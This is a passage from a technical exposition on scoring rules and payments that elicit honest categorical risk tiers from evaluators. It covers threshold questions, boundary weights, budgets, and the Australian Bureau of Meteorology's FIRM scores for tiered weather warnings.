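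Shah and colleagues tested the payment based on ρ on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with more than 200 workers in each of three experiments. The workers identified languages, animals and textures. More than 40% of all responses listed two or three options. Workers who received this payment answered differently from workers who received a fixed bonus for the same kind of list, with p-values below 0.01 in every experiment. The test treated each response as a separate data point, although responses from the same worker are probably related, so those p-values may be too small. Shah and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and they could not check whether the lists matched what the workers believed.

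### Questions with too many right answers

Asking for a range can fail because more than one range can be correct. Suppose the evaluator must name a range of neighbouring outcomes that contains the actual one with a probability of at least 90%. If she gives no harm, moderate harm and severe harm probabilities of 8%, 84% and 8%, then "none to moderate" and "moderate to severe" both reach 92%, and both would still be correct if her probabilities were slightly different. A payment rule that makes both answers optimal at all these nearby beliefs must give them equal expected payments there. Because expected payment is linear in her probabilities, the two answers must then pay the same whatever the outcome. Someone certain of severe harm would therefore lose nothing by answering "none to moderate" instead of "moderate to severe".

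Frongillo and Kash show that 90% intervals on a numerical scale cannot be elicited for this reason. Asking for the shortest such interval removes most of the ties, but they prove that it cannot be elicited either, because it can jump when the belief barely changes. Even its length cannot be elicited. The principal can instead ask for the categories that contain the 5th and 95th percentiles. A pinball payment elicits each of them, and the range from the first to the second always has a probability of at least 90%.

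### Asking two threshold questions

The principal can make both the "or" policy and the flowchart workable by asking about severe and moderate harm separately. One question is whether the probability of severe harm is above 10%. Answering "yes" pays 0.9 if severe harm occurs and minus 0.1 if it does not. The other question is whether the probability of moderate harm is above 30%. Answering "yes" pays 0.7 if moderate harm occurs and minus 0.3 if it does not. Answering "no" to either question pays nothing. The evaluator receives the sum of the two payments, and the principal works out the tier from the two answers.

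| Answers (severe, moderate) | No harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm | Tier under "or" | Tier under the flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| No, yes | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | High | Medium |
| Yes, no | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | High | High |
| Yes, yes | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | High | High |

Each answer affects only its own part of the sum, so an evaluator who maximises expected payment can treat the questions separately. The evaluator who assigns 6% to severe harm and 20% to moderate harm would expect to lose 0.04 by answering "yes" to the first question and 0.10 by answering "yes" to the second. She therefore answers "no" to both, and the principal records "low" under either policy.

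This works because the two lines cut the triangle into convex pieces. The L-shaped cell for "high" becomes three cells, each with its own answer, and the principal merges them only after the evaluator has chosen. The same method handles any set of categories with finitely many straight boundaries. The principal extends each boundary into a line across the whole triangle and asks which side of each line the belief lies on. Two beliefs on the same side of every line then belong to the same category.

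The principal has to ask both questions and pay for both answers every time, even though the answer about moderate harm doesn't affect the flowchart's result once the probability of severe harm passes 10%. Asking the second question only after a "no" to the first would restore the original problem. An evaluator who gives severe harm a probability of 11% and moderate harm 80% expects to gain 0.01 by answering "yes" to the first question. If she answers "no", she reaches the second question, where she expects to gain 0.50 by answering "yes". She would therefore answer "no" to the first question despite believing that the probability of severe harm is above 10%.

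### Observing two outcomes

Threshold questions can only approximate a curved boundary, but a second observation can reproduce some curves exactly. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* studies payments that depend on several independent outcomes with the same probabilities. For the variance, let *x* and *y* be the losses in two such cases. "Low variance" pays zero, and "high variance" pays

w × (½(x − y)² − c),

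where *c* is the cut-off and *w* is any positive amount of money. To verify the payment, expand the square and take expectations. Independence makes the expected value of *xy* equal to the expected loss squared, so

E[½(x − y)²] = ½E[x²] − E[x]E[y] + ½E[y²] = E[x²] − (E[x])².

The right-hand side is the variance, so the expected payment for "high variance" is *w* times the variance minus *c*, which is positive exactly when the variance is above the cut-off.

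With a cut-off of 4 and *w* equal to 1, an evaluator who chooses "high variance" loses 4 when both cases turn out the same and gains 46 when one ends in no harm and the other in severe harm. If her probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%, the variance is 4.7275, so she expects to gain 0.7275.

Two observations also make it possible to ask whether someone is "confident or unsure" without asking which outcome they think is most likely. The probability that two independent outcomes match is the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 1 for someone who is certain and one third for someone who finds the three outcomes equally likely. If "confident" pays 1 − *c* for a match and minus *c* otherwise, and "unsure" pays nothing, then "confident" is the best answer when that sum exceeds *c*. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* proves that, with a single observation, finding this sum is as hard as finding the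 whole distribution.

The second outcome helps because the evaluator now has a belief about pairs of outcomes, and the probability of a pair is the product of the two outcomes' probabilities. A flat boundary in the space of pairs therefore becomes a curve of degree two in the original triangle. With *k* observations, the boundaries can be nearly any curve of degree *k*.

However, no number of observations can produce the sharp corner that the "or" policy needs in its boundary. The difference in expected score between "high" and "low" would be a polynomial in the probabilities, and it would have to be zero wherever severe harm has a probability of 10% and moderate harm has a probability below 30%. A polynomial that is zero along part of a straight line is zero along the whole line, so the two answers would also tie at a belief of 10% severe and 50% moderate, where only "high" is right. The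 polynomial would change sign there too, so "low" would have the higher expected score at some nearby beliefs.

The payment also depends on what "independent" means to the respondent. Suppose an evaluator thinks an AI model is equally likely to be always safe or always severely harmful. The variance of the loss in a single case is 25. But she expects two cases to turn out the same, so *x* − *y* would be zero and she does best by answering "low variance". The payment depends only on how much she expects outcomes to vary between cases, not on her uncertainty about which kind of model she is facing.

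Replicating an experiment or rerunning a test can provide independent repeats, but a one-off event, such as the release of a particular model, provides only one outcome. For statistical models trained on data, *Multi-Observation Elicitation* suggests pairing cases with similar features and treating them as repeats. In simulations where the variance was constant but the mean followed a wave, linear models trained on such pairs estimated the variance much better than linear models of the mean and the mean square, given enough data.

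### Asking for probabilities

The most general remedy is to ask the evaluator for probabilities, score them with a strictly proper scoring rule, and compute the category from them. The shape of the categories doesn't matter, because the evaluator never chooses a category. Researchers call this *indirect elicitation*.

The principal often needs less than the full distribution. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) calls a property *k-elicitable* if it can be computed from *k* numbers that a score can elicit together. However many outcomes there are, the variance requires only two numbers, the expected loss and the expected squared loss. The evaluator with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% would report 0.65 and 5.15, so her variance is 5.15 − 0.65² = 4.7275.

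Every strictly proper score leads to the same category if the respondent can report her belief exactly. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, study respondents that cannot do this, such as a statistical model restricted to one family of distributions. In their setting, the total score is a weighted sum of the scores for each reported number, and the weights affect the result.

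For example, suppose a quantity has a true mean of 1 and a variance of 3, so its mean square is 4. The model can report only Poisson distributions, a standard family for counts in which the variance always equals the mean. If the score puts nearly all its weight on the mean, the model reports a mean and variance of about 1. If the score puts nearly all its weight on the mean square, the reported variance is about 1.56. With a cut-off of 1.2, the first score leads to the label "low variance" and the second to the correct label, "high variance". In Hu and Kash's simulations, the estimate moves steadily in one direction as a weight increases, and the best choice is often to set one weight to zero rather than to use equal weights.

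A different difficulty for human respondents is the effort of working out exact probabilities. Shah and colleagues expect reports of a full distribution to take longer and often be noisier. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*, start with a university that wants to predict how many admitted applicants will accept their offers. Applicants may not know their exact probability of accepting, and working it out is a burden, so the university asks each one to choose "low", "medium" or "high".

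If the university needs only the total, these coarse answers can be surprisingly accurate. If there are 1,000 applicants and the university uses the midpoints of three equal intervals as the probabilities, its estimate of the expected number of acceptances can be wrong by at most 167. The error is that large when every applicant's probability lies at the same end of its interval, so that all the errors are in the same direction.

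Kahng and colleagues prevent this by shifting the thresholds at random for each applicant. With three options, they draw a number *r* between 0 and 0.5, place the thresholds at 0.5 − *r* and 1 − *r*, and count the answers as 0, 0.5 and 1. An applicant with a probability of 20% answers "low" when *r* is below 0.3, which happens 60% of the time, and otherwise "medium". Her answers therefore average 0.4 × 0.5, which equals her probability of 20%. Errors for different applicants tend to cancel, and for 1,000 applicants the root-mean-square error in the total is at most about 8.

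Each applicant still answers a question about intervals, so there are payments that reward the honest answer. If the university also has a reasonable forecast for each applicant, it can choose better thresholds in advance, which reduced the squared error considerably in simulations. The method recovers a total or an average over many people but not any one person's probability, so a principal who relies on a single evaluator must still choose between asking a few well-placed threshold questions and asking for the full set of probabilities.

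## How the payments are constrained

After choosing her thresholds, a principal still has to decide how much money to attach to each one. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the construction for ordered tiers, the payment was the sum of *y* − *t* over every threshold *t* below the reported tier, and the principal could multiply each term by a positive number. Every payment that elicits the tiers has this form, apart from an added amount that depends only on the outcome. The principal can therefore choose how much money to attach to each threshold, but the threshold determines the ratio of reward to penalty.

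### All the payments for ordered tiers

Take two neighbouring tiers with a threshold *t* between them. Suppose the upper tier pays R more than the lower one if the event happens, and Q less if it does not. An evaluator with belief *p* then expects the upper tier to pay

pR − (1 − p)Q

more than the lower one. Both tiers are right answers when *p* equals *t*, so this must be zero there, which means that tR = (1 − t)Q. The reward and the penalty therefore stand in the ratio 1 − *t* to *t*. At a threshold of 1% the reward must be 99 times the penalty, at 10% it must be nine times the penalty, and at 50% the two must be equal.

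The sum R + Q is the threshold's *boundary weight*, written *w*. (It is unrelated to the weight of a site in a power diagram.) Then R = w(1 − t) and Q = wt, so the upper tier's advantage is w(y − t) for either outcome, and its expected advantage is w(p − t). The upper tier must be the better answer at beliefs above *t*, so *w* must be positive.

The same argument applies at every threshold. Adding up the steps from the lowest tier to the reported tier *r* gives the general formula

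S(r, y) = κ(y) + the sum of w(y − t) over all thresholds t at or below tier r,

where each threshold has its own *w*. The term κ(y) is what the lowest tier pays. It can be any two amounts, one for each outcome, because the evaluator receives it whatever she answers. Conversely, any payment of this form elicits the tiers, because multiplying a step by a positive number does not change where it stops being worthwhile.

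As an example, take thresholds of 1%, 10% and 50%, set every boundary weight to 1, and let κ be zero.

| Tier | Range of beliefs | Event happens | No event | Expected at 5% | Expected at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimal" | below 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Low" | 1% to 10% | 0.99 | −0.01 | **0.04** | 0.29 |
| "Moderate" | 10% to 50% | 1.89 | −0.11 | −0.01 | **0.49** |
| "High" | above 50% | 2.39 | −0.61 | −0.46 | 0.29 |

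An evaluator who puts the probability at 5% does best to report "low", and one who puts it at 30% does best to report "moderate". When κ is zero, an honest evaluator never expects to lose money, because she passes only the thresholds that add to her expected payment. She can still lose up to 0.61 in a particular case.

Lambert's Caltech workshop abstract describes the payments for both continuous and finite-valued statistics "essentially as weighted averages of base functions". Here the base functions are the steps *y* − *t*. For continuous statistics, Steinwart and colleagues derive a formula that also combines a weighted integral over thresholds with a term that depends only on the outcome.

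*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) expresses each step as a loss. The loss is *t* if the report is above the threshold and the event does not happen, and 1 − *t* if the report is at or below the threshold and the event happens. This gives the same incentives as the payment *y* − *t*, because the two differ only by an amount that depends on the outcome and not on the report. The paper traces the idea of building every proper score for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events from such pieces to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989).

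### What a wrong tier costs

An evaluator who reports the wrong side of a threshold gives up

w × |p − t|

in expected payment, where |p − t| is the distance between her belief and the threshold. If her report crosses several thresholds wrongly, she gives up the sum of these amounts. In the table, an evaluator with a belief of 5% who answers "high" crosses the thresholds at 10% and 50%. She gives up 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, the difference between 0.04 and −0.46.

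The formula explains why incentives are weak for rare events. Every belief below a 1% threshold is within one percentage point of it, so an evaluator who is certain that the event cannot happen loses only 0.01 by answering "low" instead of "minimal". An evaluator also loses little by understating a small risk. If her belief is 2% and she answers "minimal", she expects to forgo 0.99 in one case out of fifty and save 0.01 in the others, for an average loss of 0.01. She loses much more only if she hides a large risk. With a belief of 60%, answering "minimal" loses her 0.59 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 1.19 on average.

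Because the costs add up, a report that is further from the right tier in the same direction always costs more, a property called *order sensitivity*. *Order-sensitivity and equivariance of scoring functions* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2019) defines it for numbers. A forecast that lies between the true value and another forecast must have at least as good an expected score as that other forecast. The definition does not compare errors in opposite directions. At a belief of 30%, "low" and "high" are both one tier away from "moderate", and both happen to cost 0.20. If the boundary at 10% had a larger weight than the one at 50%, "low" would cost more than "high".

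Payments for other categorical properties can lack order sensitivity. Fissler and Ziegel report Lambert's result that, for a property with finitely many values, if one payment that elicits the property is order-sensitive, then all of them are. They give the most likely outcome as an example of a property with no order-sensitive payment. Suppose an evaluator assigns probabilities of 50% to no harm, 10% to moderate harm and 40% to severe harm. If a correct prediction pays one unit, the expected payment is 0.50 for predicting "none", 0.10 for "moderate" and 0.40 for "severe". "Severe" therefore has a higher expected payment than "moderate", even though it is further from the most likely outcome, "none".

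Any payment that elicits the most likely category will sometimes penalise a near miss more than a distant one. If a respondent believes that no harm and severe harm each have a 50% chance, "none" and "severe" are both right and "moderate" is wrong, so "moderate" must have a lower expected payment than either. Expected payments change continuously with the belief. If the belief shifts slightly towards no harm, "moderate" therefore still pays less on average than "severe", although "none" is now the only right answer and "moderate" is closer to it. A principal who wants near misses to cost less than distant ones should instead ask for the category that contains the median, or for a tier of expected loss.

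### Comparison with the Brier score

The Brier score is made from the same steps. Ehm and colleagues show that it has a threshold at every probability from 0 to 1, with the boundary weight spread evenly at a density of 2. If an evaluator with belief *p* reports *q*, her report is on the wrong side of every threshold between them. Integrating 2|p − t| over that range gives (q − p)², her expected loss from misreporting under the Brier score.

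Suppose an evaluator believes an event has a 5% probability, and a policy has a single threshold at 10%. If she reports just above 10%, the event goes in the wrong tier. Under the Brier score, this lowers her expected score by about 0.05² = 0.0025. Under the two-tier payment with a boundary weight of 1, it lowers her expected payment by 0.05, which is 20 times as much. This is because the two-tier payment puts all its weight at 10%, while the Brier score puts most of its weight on thresholds that her misreport doesn't cross.

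For larger misreports, she loses more under the Brier score than under the two-tier payment. Under the two-tier payment, she loses the same 0.05 whether she acts as if the probability were 11% or 95%. Under the Brier score, she loses 0.81 if she reports 95%, and more than 0.05 for any report above about 27%.

Like the two-tier payment, any payment with finitely many thresholds does not penalize misreports that stay between two adjacent thresholds. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) describes a similar effect in a score for forecasts that guide a search. Which of two possibilities the searcher checks first depends on whether the ratio of their forecast probabilities exceeds a threshold set by the costs of checking. If those costs can produce only finitely many thresholds, the expected score typically stays constant as the ratio varies between two adjacent ones.

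The two-tier payment and the Brier score also reward investigation differently. Suppose an evaluator with a belief of 10% could run a test that is equally likely to lower her belief to zero or raise it to 20%. Under a two-tier payment with a threshold at 10% and a boundary weight of 1, her expected payment is zero without the test. With the test, she answers "high" half the time and then expects 0.10, so the test is worth 0.05. Under the Brier score, it is worth 0.01, the variance that the test adds to her belief. If her belief is instead 60% and the test would move it to 50% or 70%, she would answer "high" either way, so the test is worth nothing under the two-tier payment but still 0.01 under the Brier score.

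A principal who wants precise probabilities but cares especially about one threshold can add the two payments together. The Brier part lowers the expected payment for every misreport, and the extra step at 10% lowers it further for misreports that cross that threshold. Frongillo and Kash give an example in which the highest expected payment at each belief forms a smooth quadratic curve. They add a kink to this curve and show that the new curve still elicits the same information. An isolated step in the payment produces such a kink.

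### Budgets and payments that are never negative

Many principals cannot fine their evaluators. In the four-tier example, the largest loss is 0.61, so the principal could avoid negative payments by adding a flat fee of 0.61 to every entry, which would make the highest payment 3.00. But losses occur only when the event does not happen, so she can use the outcome-only term to add 0.61 in that case alone. No payment is then negative, and the highest is only 2.39. Steinwart and colleagues use the outcome-only term in their own formula for a similar purpose, to keep penalties from falling below zero.

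Multiplying every payment by the same positive number does not change the incentives either, which lets the principal fit the payments to a budget. The lecture slides *07 Beliefs* give the corresponding rule for the quadratic score, which remains strictly proper when the squared error is multiplied by a positive number and each outcome has its own fixed bonus. If the most the principal can pay is $1,000, the four-tier payments become:

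| Tier | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimal" | $0 | $255 |
| "Low" | $414 | $251 |
| "Moderate" | $791 | $209 |
| "High" | $1,000 | $0 |

Most of the money in these payments gives evaluators no extra reason to answer honestly. An evaluator who puts the probability at 2% expects about $254 if she answers "low" and about $250 if she answers "minimal", so she gains about $4 by answering honestly.

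Moving all the money to the 1% threshold helps only a little. With payments between zero and a maximum of B, the reward w(1 − t) for crossing a threshold cannot exceed B, so *w* cannot exceed B/(1 − t). An evaluator who overstates a risk by crossing *t* therefore loses at most

B × t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 1% and a budget of $1,000, that is about $10. The evaluator who believes the probability is 2% would also lose about $10 by understating it. No design within the budget can do better on a single case, because the payments for the two tiers can differ by at most $1,000 when the event happens and must differ by only 1/99 as much when it doesn't.

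With several thresholds, the boundary weights share one budget. If payments must lie between zero and B, the sum of w(1 − t) over all thresholds cannot exceed B, and neither can the sum of wt. The $1,000 table has a weight of $418 at each threshold. The principal could instead make each weight inversely proportional to its threshold, so that every step up costs the evaluator the same amount when the event does not happen. The weights would then be about $917 at 1%, $92 at 10% and $18 at 50%.

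This roughly doubles the loss for an evaluator at 2% who answers "minimal", from $4 to $9. But an evaluator at 20% who answers "low" would also lose only $9, compared with $42 under equal weights, because strengthening the incentive at the lowest threshold takes money from the incentive at the 10% threshold.

### Choosing the boundary weights

Fissler and Ziegel advise a decision-maker who knows what a wrong forecast would cost her to let the score reflect that cost. For tiers, this determines both the thresholds and the boundary weights. Suppose a company will take one extra precaution each time the reported tier rises. The precautions limit the damage from a break-in but do not make one less likely. If a precaution costs C and saves L when a break-in happens, its net benefit is

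yL − C = L(y − C/L).

As with the umbrella, the threshold is the ratio C/L. The boundary weight is L, the damage that the precaution would prevent. Ehm and colleagues also interpret the threshold as the *cost-loss ratio* in a standard model of decisions based on forecasts.

For example, a backup that costs $1,000 and would save $100,000 has a threshold of 1% and a weight of $100,000. A monitoring contract that costs $20,000 and would save $200,000 has a threshold of 10% and a weight of $200,000. The company can divide both weights by a thousand to make the payment affordable. An evaluator who names the wrong tier then loses one thousandth of what the company expects to lose by choosing the wrong precautions. This works if the savings from different precautions add up and the evaluator has no other stake in the answer.

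Often a policy states thresholds without giving any costs, and then the principal's choice of weights can decide which of two evaluators appears better. Suppose both of them assess the same 100 cases, ten of which end in a break-in, with thresholds of 10% and 50%. Ana puts 40 cases above 10%, including all ten break-ins, but never answers "high". Ben puts only 12 cases above 10%, including six break-ins, and he answers "high" for those six and for two others. With a charge of *t* for each false alarm and 1 − *t* for each miss, their total losses before weighting are:

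| Evaluator | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 50% | Total with equal weights | Total with triple weight at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Ben | 4.2 | 3.0 | **7.2** | 15.6 |

Ben does better with equal weights, and Ana does better when the 10% threshold counts three times as much. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss at every threshold in a graph called a *Murphy diagram*. If one forecaster has the lower loss at every threshold, she ranks higher under any choice of weights. Otherwise the ranking depends on the weights, as it does for Ana and Ben. Fissler and Ziegel therefore want the principal to fix the score before looking at the data, so that nobody can manipulate the ranking afterwards.

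Larger weights do not make it easier to tell good evaluators from bad ones, because they magnify luck as much as skill. A forecaster's expected quadratic score consists of her own error and a term for "irreducible randomness" that is the same for every contestant (Aldous 2019). For an example with tiers, suppose the cases are independent and each has a true probability of 5%. An evaluator who always answers "moderate" earns 0.05*w* less per case on average than one who always answers "low", where *w* is the weight at the 10% threshold, but the difference varies from case to case with a standard deviation of about 0.22*w*. Whatever the value of *w*, it takes about 76 cases before the average difference is twice its standard error, or about 800 if the threshold is 1% and the true probability is 0.5%.

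### When three cells meet

With three or more possible outcomes, the principal may lose her freedom to choose the weights. The question of which outcome is most likely is a simple case. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* draws its cells for sun, rain and snow, which meet at the centre of the triangle. Each pair of answers must tie where their two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected advantages must have the form

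D(sun, rain) = a(p(sun) − p(rain)),
D(rain, snow) = b(p(rain) − p(snow)),
D(sun, snow) = c(p(sun) − p(snow)),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the three boundary weights. The first two advantages must add up to the third at every belief. Someone certain of sun has advantages of *a*, 0 and *c*, so *a* must equal *c*. Someone certain of snow has advantages of 0, −*b* and −*c*, so *b* must equal *c* as well.

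All three weights are therefore equal. Every payment that elicits the most likely outcome gives the same reward for each correct prediction, plus an amount that depends only on the weather. If a principal who cares most about snow paid two units for correctly predicting it and one unit for any other correct prediction, a forecaster who gives sun 60% and snow 40% would expect 0.8 units from answering "snow" and 0.6 from answering "sun". She would then answer "snow", even though she thinks sun is more likely.

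The weights need not be equal in general. Write *s* and *m* for the probabilities of severe and moderate harm, and suppose that "high" ties with "low" at *s* = 10% while "medium" ties with "low" at *m* = 30%. With weights *a* and *b*, the boundary between "high" and "medium" must lie where

a(s − 0.1) = b(m − 0.3).

With *m* on the horizontal axis, this line has slope b/a. If the policy raises the cut-off for "high" by one percentage point for every ten points of moderate harm above 30%, the weight for moderate harm must be a tenth of the weight for severe harm. The policy's third boundary therefore fixes the ratio of the two weights, even if the principal would prefer to pay differently.

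Frongillo and Kash use a result of Aurenhammer's to prove a general theorem for simple divisions, which in a plane have only three cells at each corner. Any two sets of sites that produce the same cells must have the same shape. One can enlarge, shrink or slide the whole set, but cannot move one site independently of the others.

This carries over to payments because an answer with site *s* pays 2s(*o*), plus a constant specific to that answer, when outcome *o* occurs. Scaling up the sites multiplies all the differences between payments by the same number. Shifting every site by the same amount adds an equal sum to every answer's payment for a given outcome. The boundaries then determine the constants, up to a flat fee common to all answers. So the principal can choose only the overall scale of the payments and a term that depends only on the outcome. Frongillo and Witkowski use the same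 geometry to show that many known methods for scoring respondents against each other are unique up to rescaling and shifting.

The theorem as printed does not exclude yes-or-no events, but its conclusion fails for them when there are three or more tiers. In the earlier example with thresholds of 10% and 40%, both boundary weights were 1, and "high" paid 1.5 if the event happened and −0.5 if it didn't. Raising the second weight to 5 changes these amounts to 3.9 and −2.1 and leaves the other two tiers' payments unchanged. Both payment schemes elicit the same tiers, but rescaling the payments and adding an amount that depends only on the outcome cannot turn one scheme into the other. The probabilities of a yes-or-no event lie on a line, where the lowest and highest tiers share no boundary, so no third tie constrains the payments.

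The boundaries between tiers of expected loss never meet, so a principal who uses such tiers can choose each boundary weight separately, however many outcomes there are.

A principal who asks for the category that contains the median can also choose how much to charge for different mistakes. In the triangle for no harm, moderate harm and severe harm, the three cells all meet only at a point on the edge, and "none" and "severe" share no boundary inside. The principal could charge one unit for a mistake between "none" and "moderate", five for a mistake between "moderate" and "severe", and therefore six for a mistake between "none" and "severe". An evaluator who gives the outcomes probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% expects to be charged 1.85 for answering "none", 1.65 for "moderate" and 4.15 for "severe", so she still answers "moderate", the median category. Ehm and colleagues state the general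 version for quantiles, in which the principal can stretch or compress the scale on which she measures errors however she likes, as long as she keeps its order.

Corners where four cells meet can also leave some freedom in the payments. For example, the pair of threshold questions about severe and moderate harm divides the triangle into four cells that meet at one point. The advantage of "yes" over "no" on severe harm must have the same weight whatever the answer on moderate harm, and vice versa, but the two weights can be set independently. If a three-way question puts too little money on severe harm, the principal can therefore split it into two questions and choose a weight for each.

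## Ordered risk tiers: the example of weather warnings

Weather services issue warnings in tiers every day, and within hours or days they can compare each warning with the weather that followed. They usually score forecasters with penalties instead of money, but the incentive problem is the same. Researchers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology have worked out penalties that make the honest tier the best one to issue, and have shown that several popular performance measures reward forecasters for issuing a different one.

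### Tiers of likelihood and tiers of magnitude

A "low", "medium" or "high" chance of lightning is a tier of likelihood. Lightning either occurs or doesn't, and the tiers divide the forecaster's probability into ranges, as the risk tiers did in earlier examples. A "gale warning" refers to a tier of magnitude. The outcome is a wind speed, which falls into one of the tiers, so everyone can see afterwards whether the wind reached gale force.

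Besides defining a gale, a weather service must decide how likely one has to be before a forecaster issues a warning. Otherwise, a forecaster who thinks the wind has a 35% chance of reaching gale force won't know whether to warn of a gale. The service therefore needs a rule that assigns a tier to every belief a forecaster might hold. Meteorologists call this rule a *forecast directive*. A score is *consistent* with a directive if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by following the directive.

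### A penalty table for wind warnings

Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, build a family of consistent scores that they call FIRM, for "fixed risk multicategory". For tiers of magnitude, the service chooses three things:

- the cut-offs between tiers, in the units of the outcome (the paper calls them category thresholds);
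- a positive weight for each cut-off, which reflects how much it matters to forecast on the correct side;
- a *risk parameter* α between 0 and 1. At a cut-off with weight *w*, a miss costs αw and a false alarm costs (1 − α)w.

The example is a marine wind service with cut-offs at 25, 34 and 48 knots. The weights are 1, 1 and 2, and α is 0.7. A forecast receives a penalty for every cut-off between it and the observed wind. The following table shows the resulting penalties.

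| Forecast | Observed: 25 knots or less | 25 to 34 | 34 to 48 | Above 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Strong wind warning | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Gale warning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Storm warning | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Missing a storm entirely costs 2.8, and a storm warning on a calm day costs 1.2.

These penalties work like the pinball payment for quantiles, with a weight added at each cut-off. Whatever the weights, forecasting above a cut-off is better when the forecaster's probability that the wind will exceed it is greater than 1 − α, which is 30% in this example. She should therefore forecast the highest tier that she thinks the wind has more than a 30% chance of reaching.

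Taggart and colleagues state the same directive as "forecast a category which contains an α-quantile" of the forecaster's distribution, here the 70th percentile.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 40% to no warning, 25% to strong wind, 20% to gale and 15% to storm. The wind has a 60% chance of exceeding 25 knots, a 35% chance of exceeding 34 and a 15% chance of exceeding 48. Under the directive, she should issue a gale warning, even though "no warning" is the most likely tier. Her expected penalty is 0.525 for a gale warning, 0.575 for a strong wind warning, 0.825 for a storm warning and 0.875 for no warning.

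Under the cost-loss interpretation described earlier, if the precaution at a cut-off costs C and prevents a loss of L, then α equals 1 − C/L and the weight equals L. FIRM assumes that the ratio C/L is the same at every cut-off, though the amounts may differ. When a service can't estimate the amounts, Taggart and colleagues suggest making each weight inversely proportional to how often the weather exceeds that cut-off, so that frequent minor events don't outweigh rare serious ones.

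Using a different α for each cut-off can make the middle tier a worse choice than either extreme, even when the forecaster thinks it by far the most likely. Suppose there are two equally weighted cut-offs, and she should forecast above the first only if she is at least 90% sure the outcome will exceed it, but above the second if she is at least 10% sure. If she gives the three tiers probabilities of 16%, 68% and 16%, the outcome has an 84% chance of exceeding the first cut-off, which is too low, and a 16% chance of exceeding the second, which is high enough. Her expected penalty is about 0.23 for either the lowest or the highest tier and 0.29 for the middle one. Taggart and colleagues advise public services to use a single α or to issue a separate warning for each cut-off.

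### Near misses, and tiers of likelihood

The wind table treats gales of 35 knots and 47 knots alike. A service may prefer a smaller penalty for a forecaster who issued no gale warning when the wind reached only 35 knots. Taggart and colleagues therefore make the penalty depend on how far the outcome was from the cut-off, up to a distance *a*. The penalty for a miss at a cut-off is αw times the amount by which the outcome exceeded the cut-off, and the penalty for a false alarm is (1 − α)w times the shortfall, with both amounts capped at *a*.

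The discount can change which tier a forecaster should choose. Suppose there is a single cut-off of 34 knots, with α at 0.7, a weight of 1 and *a* equal to 5 knots. A forecaster thinks there is a 35% chance that the wind will be 35 knots and a 65% chance that it will be 24 knots. Without the discount she should warn, because her expected penalty is 0.195 if she warns and 0.245 if she doesn't. With the discount she should not warn. Her expected penalty for staying silent is still 0.245, because a miss would be by one knot, but her expected penalty for warning rises to 0.975, because a false alarm would be by 10 knots, which is counted as the maximum of five. A service that adds the discount to its score must therefore also change its directive to forecasters.

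The new directive is to forecast the tier that contains a *Huber quantile*. This is the value *x* at which α times the expected excess above *x* equals (1 − α) times the expected shortfall below it, with each excess and shortfall capped at *a* before averaging. As *a* shrinks towards zero, the Huber quantile becomes the ordinary quantile. With no cap it becomes an *expectile*, which depends on how extreme the worst outcomes are, and if α is also one half, it is the mean. One practical drawback is that the service has to record actual wind speeds as well as tiers. Another is that few people have heard of a Huber quantile.

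FIRM covers tiers of likelihood as a special case, with α set to one half and no cap. If lightning counts as 1 and no lightning as 0, the mean is the probability of lightning. A forecast above the threshold *t* is wrong by *t* if no lightning occurs, and a forecast below *t* is wrong by 1 − *t* if lightning occurs. Doubling the penalties to remove the factor of one half gives the general payment for ordered tiers with the sign reversed.

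Taggart and colleagues use thresholds of 33% and 67% for lightning. With equal weights, the penalty for "low" is 1 if lightning occurs and 0 otherwise, the penalty for "high" is 1 if it does not occur and 0 otherwise, and the penalty for "medium" is 0.33 either way. If a forecaster believes lightning has a 50% chance, "medium" is the best answer, with an expected penalty of 0.33 against 0.50 for "low" or "high".

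### Uses in the Australian weather service

The Bureau's thunderstorm outlooks have three tiers of likelihood, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) scores them with FIRM at thresholds of 9.5% and 29.5%. Over tropical Australian waters, whether the meteorologists or an automated system did better depended on the threshold at which a user acts. A newer automated system, tested on past weather, generally did better than both.

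*Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) applies FIRM to the district forecasts behind Australia's heatwave warnings. It compares them with an imaginary service that never forecasts a severe or extreme heatwave. This benchmark is useful because, when warnings are rarely needed, a service can look accurate without ever issuing one. The Bureau also runs a general verification system called Jive, which produces daily dashboards. Jive began as a research project in 2015 and became operational in 2022 (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024).

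Taggart and colleagues tested FIRM on two years of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They compared an automated system with the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand. The cut-offs were 50 and 100 millimetres in a day, with weights of 1 and 4, and α was 0.75. Rainfall exceeded 50 millimetres in 524 of 78,713 cases. The official forecasts would have produced 877 warnings and the automated system 433.

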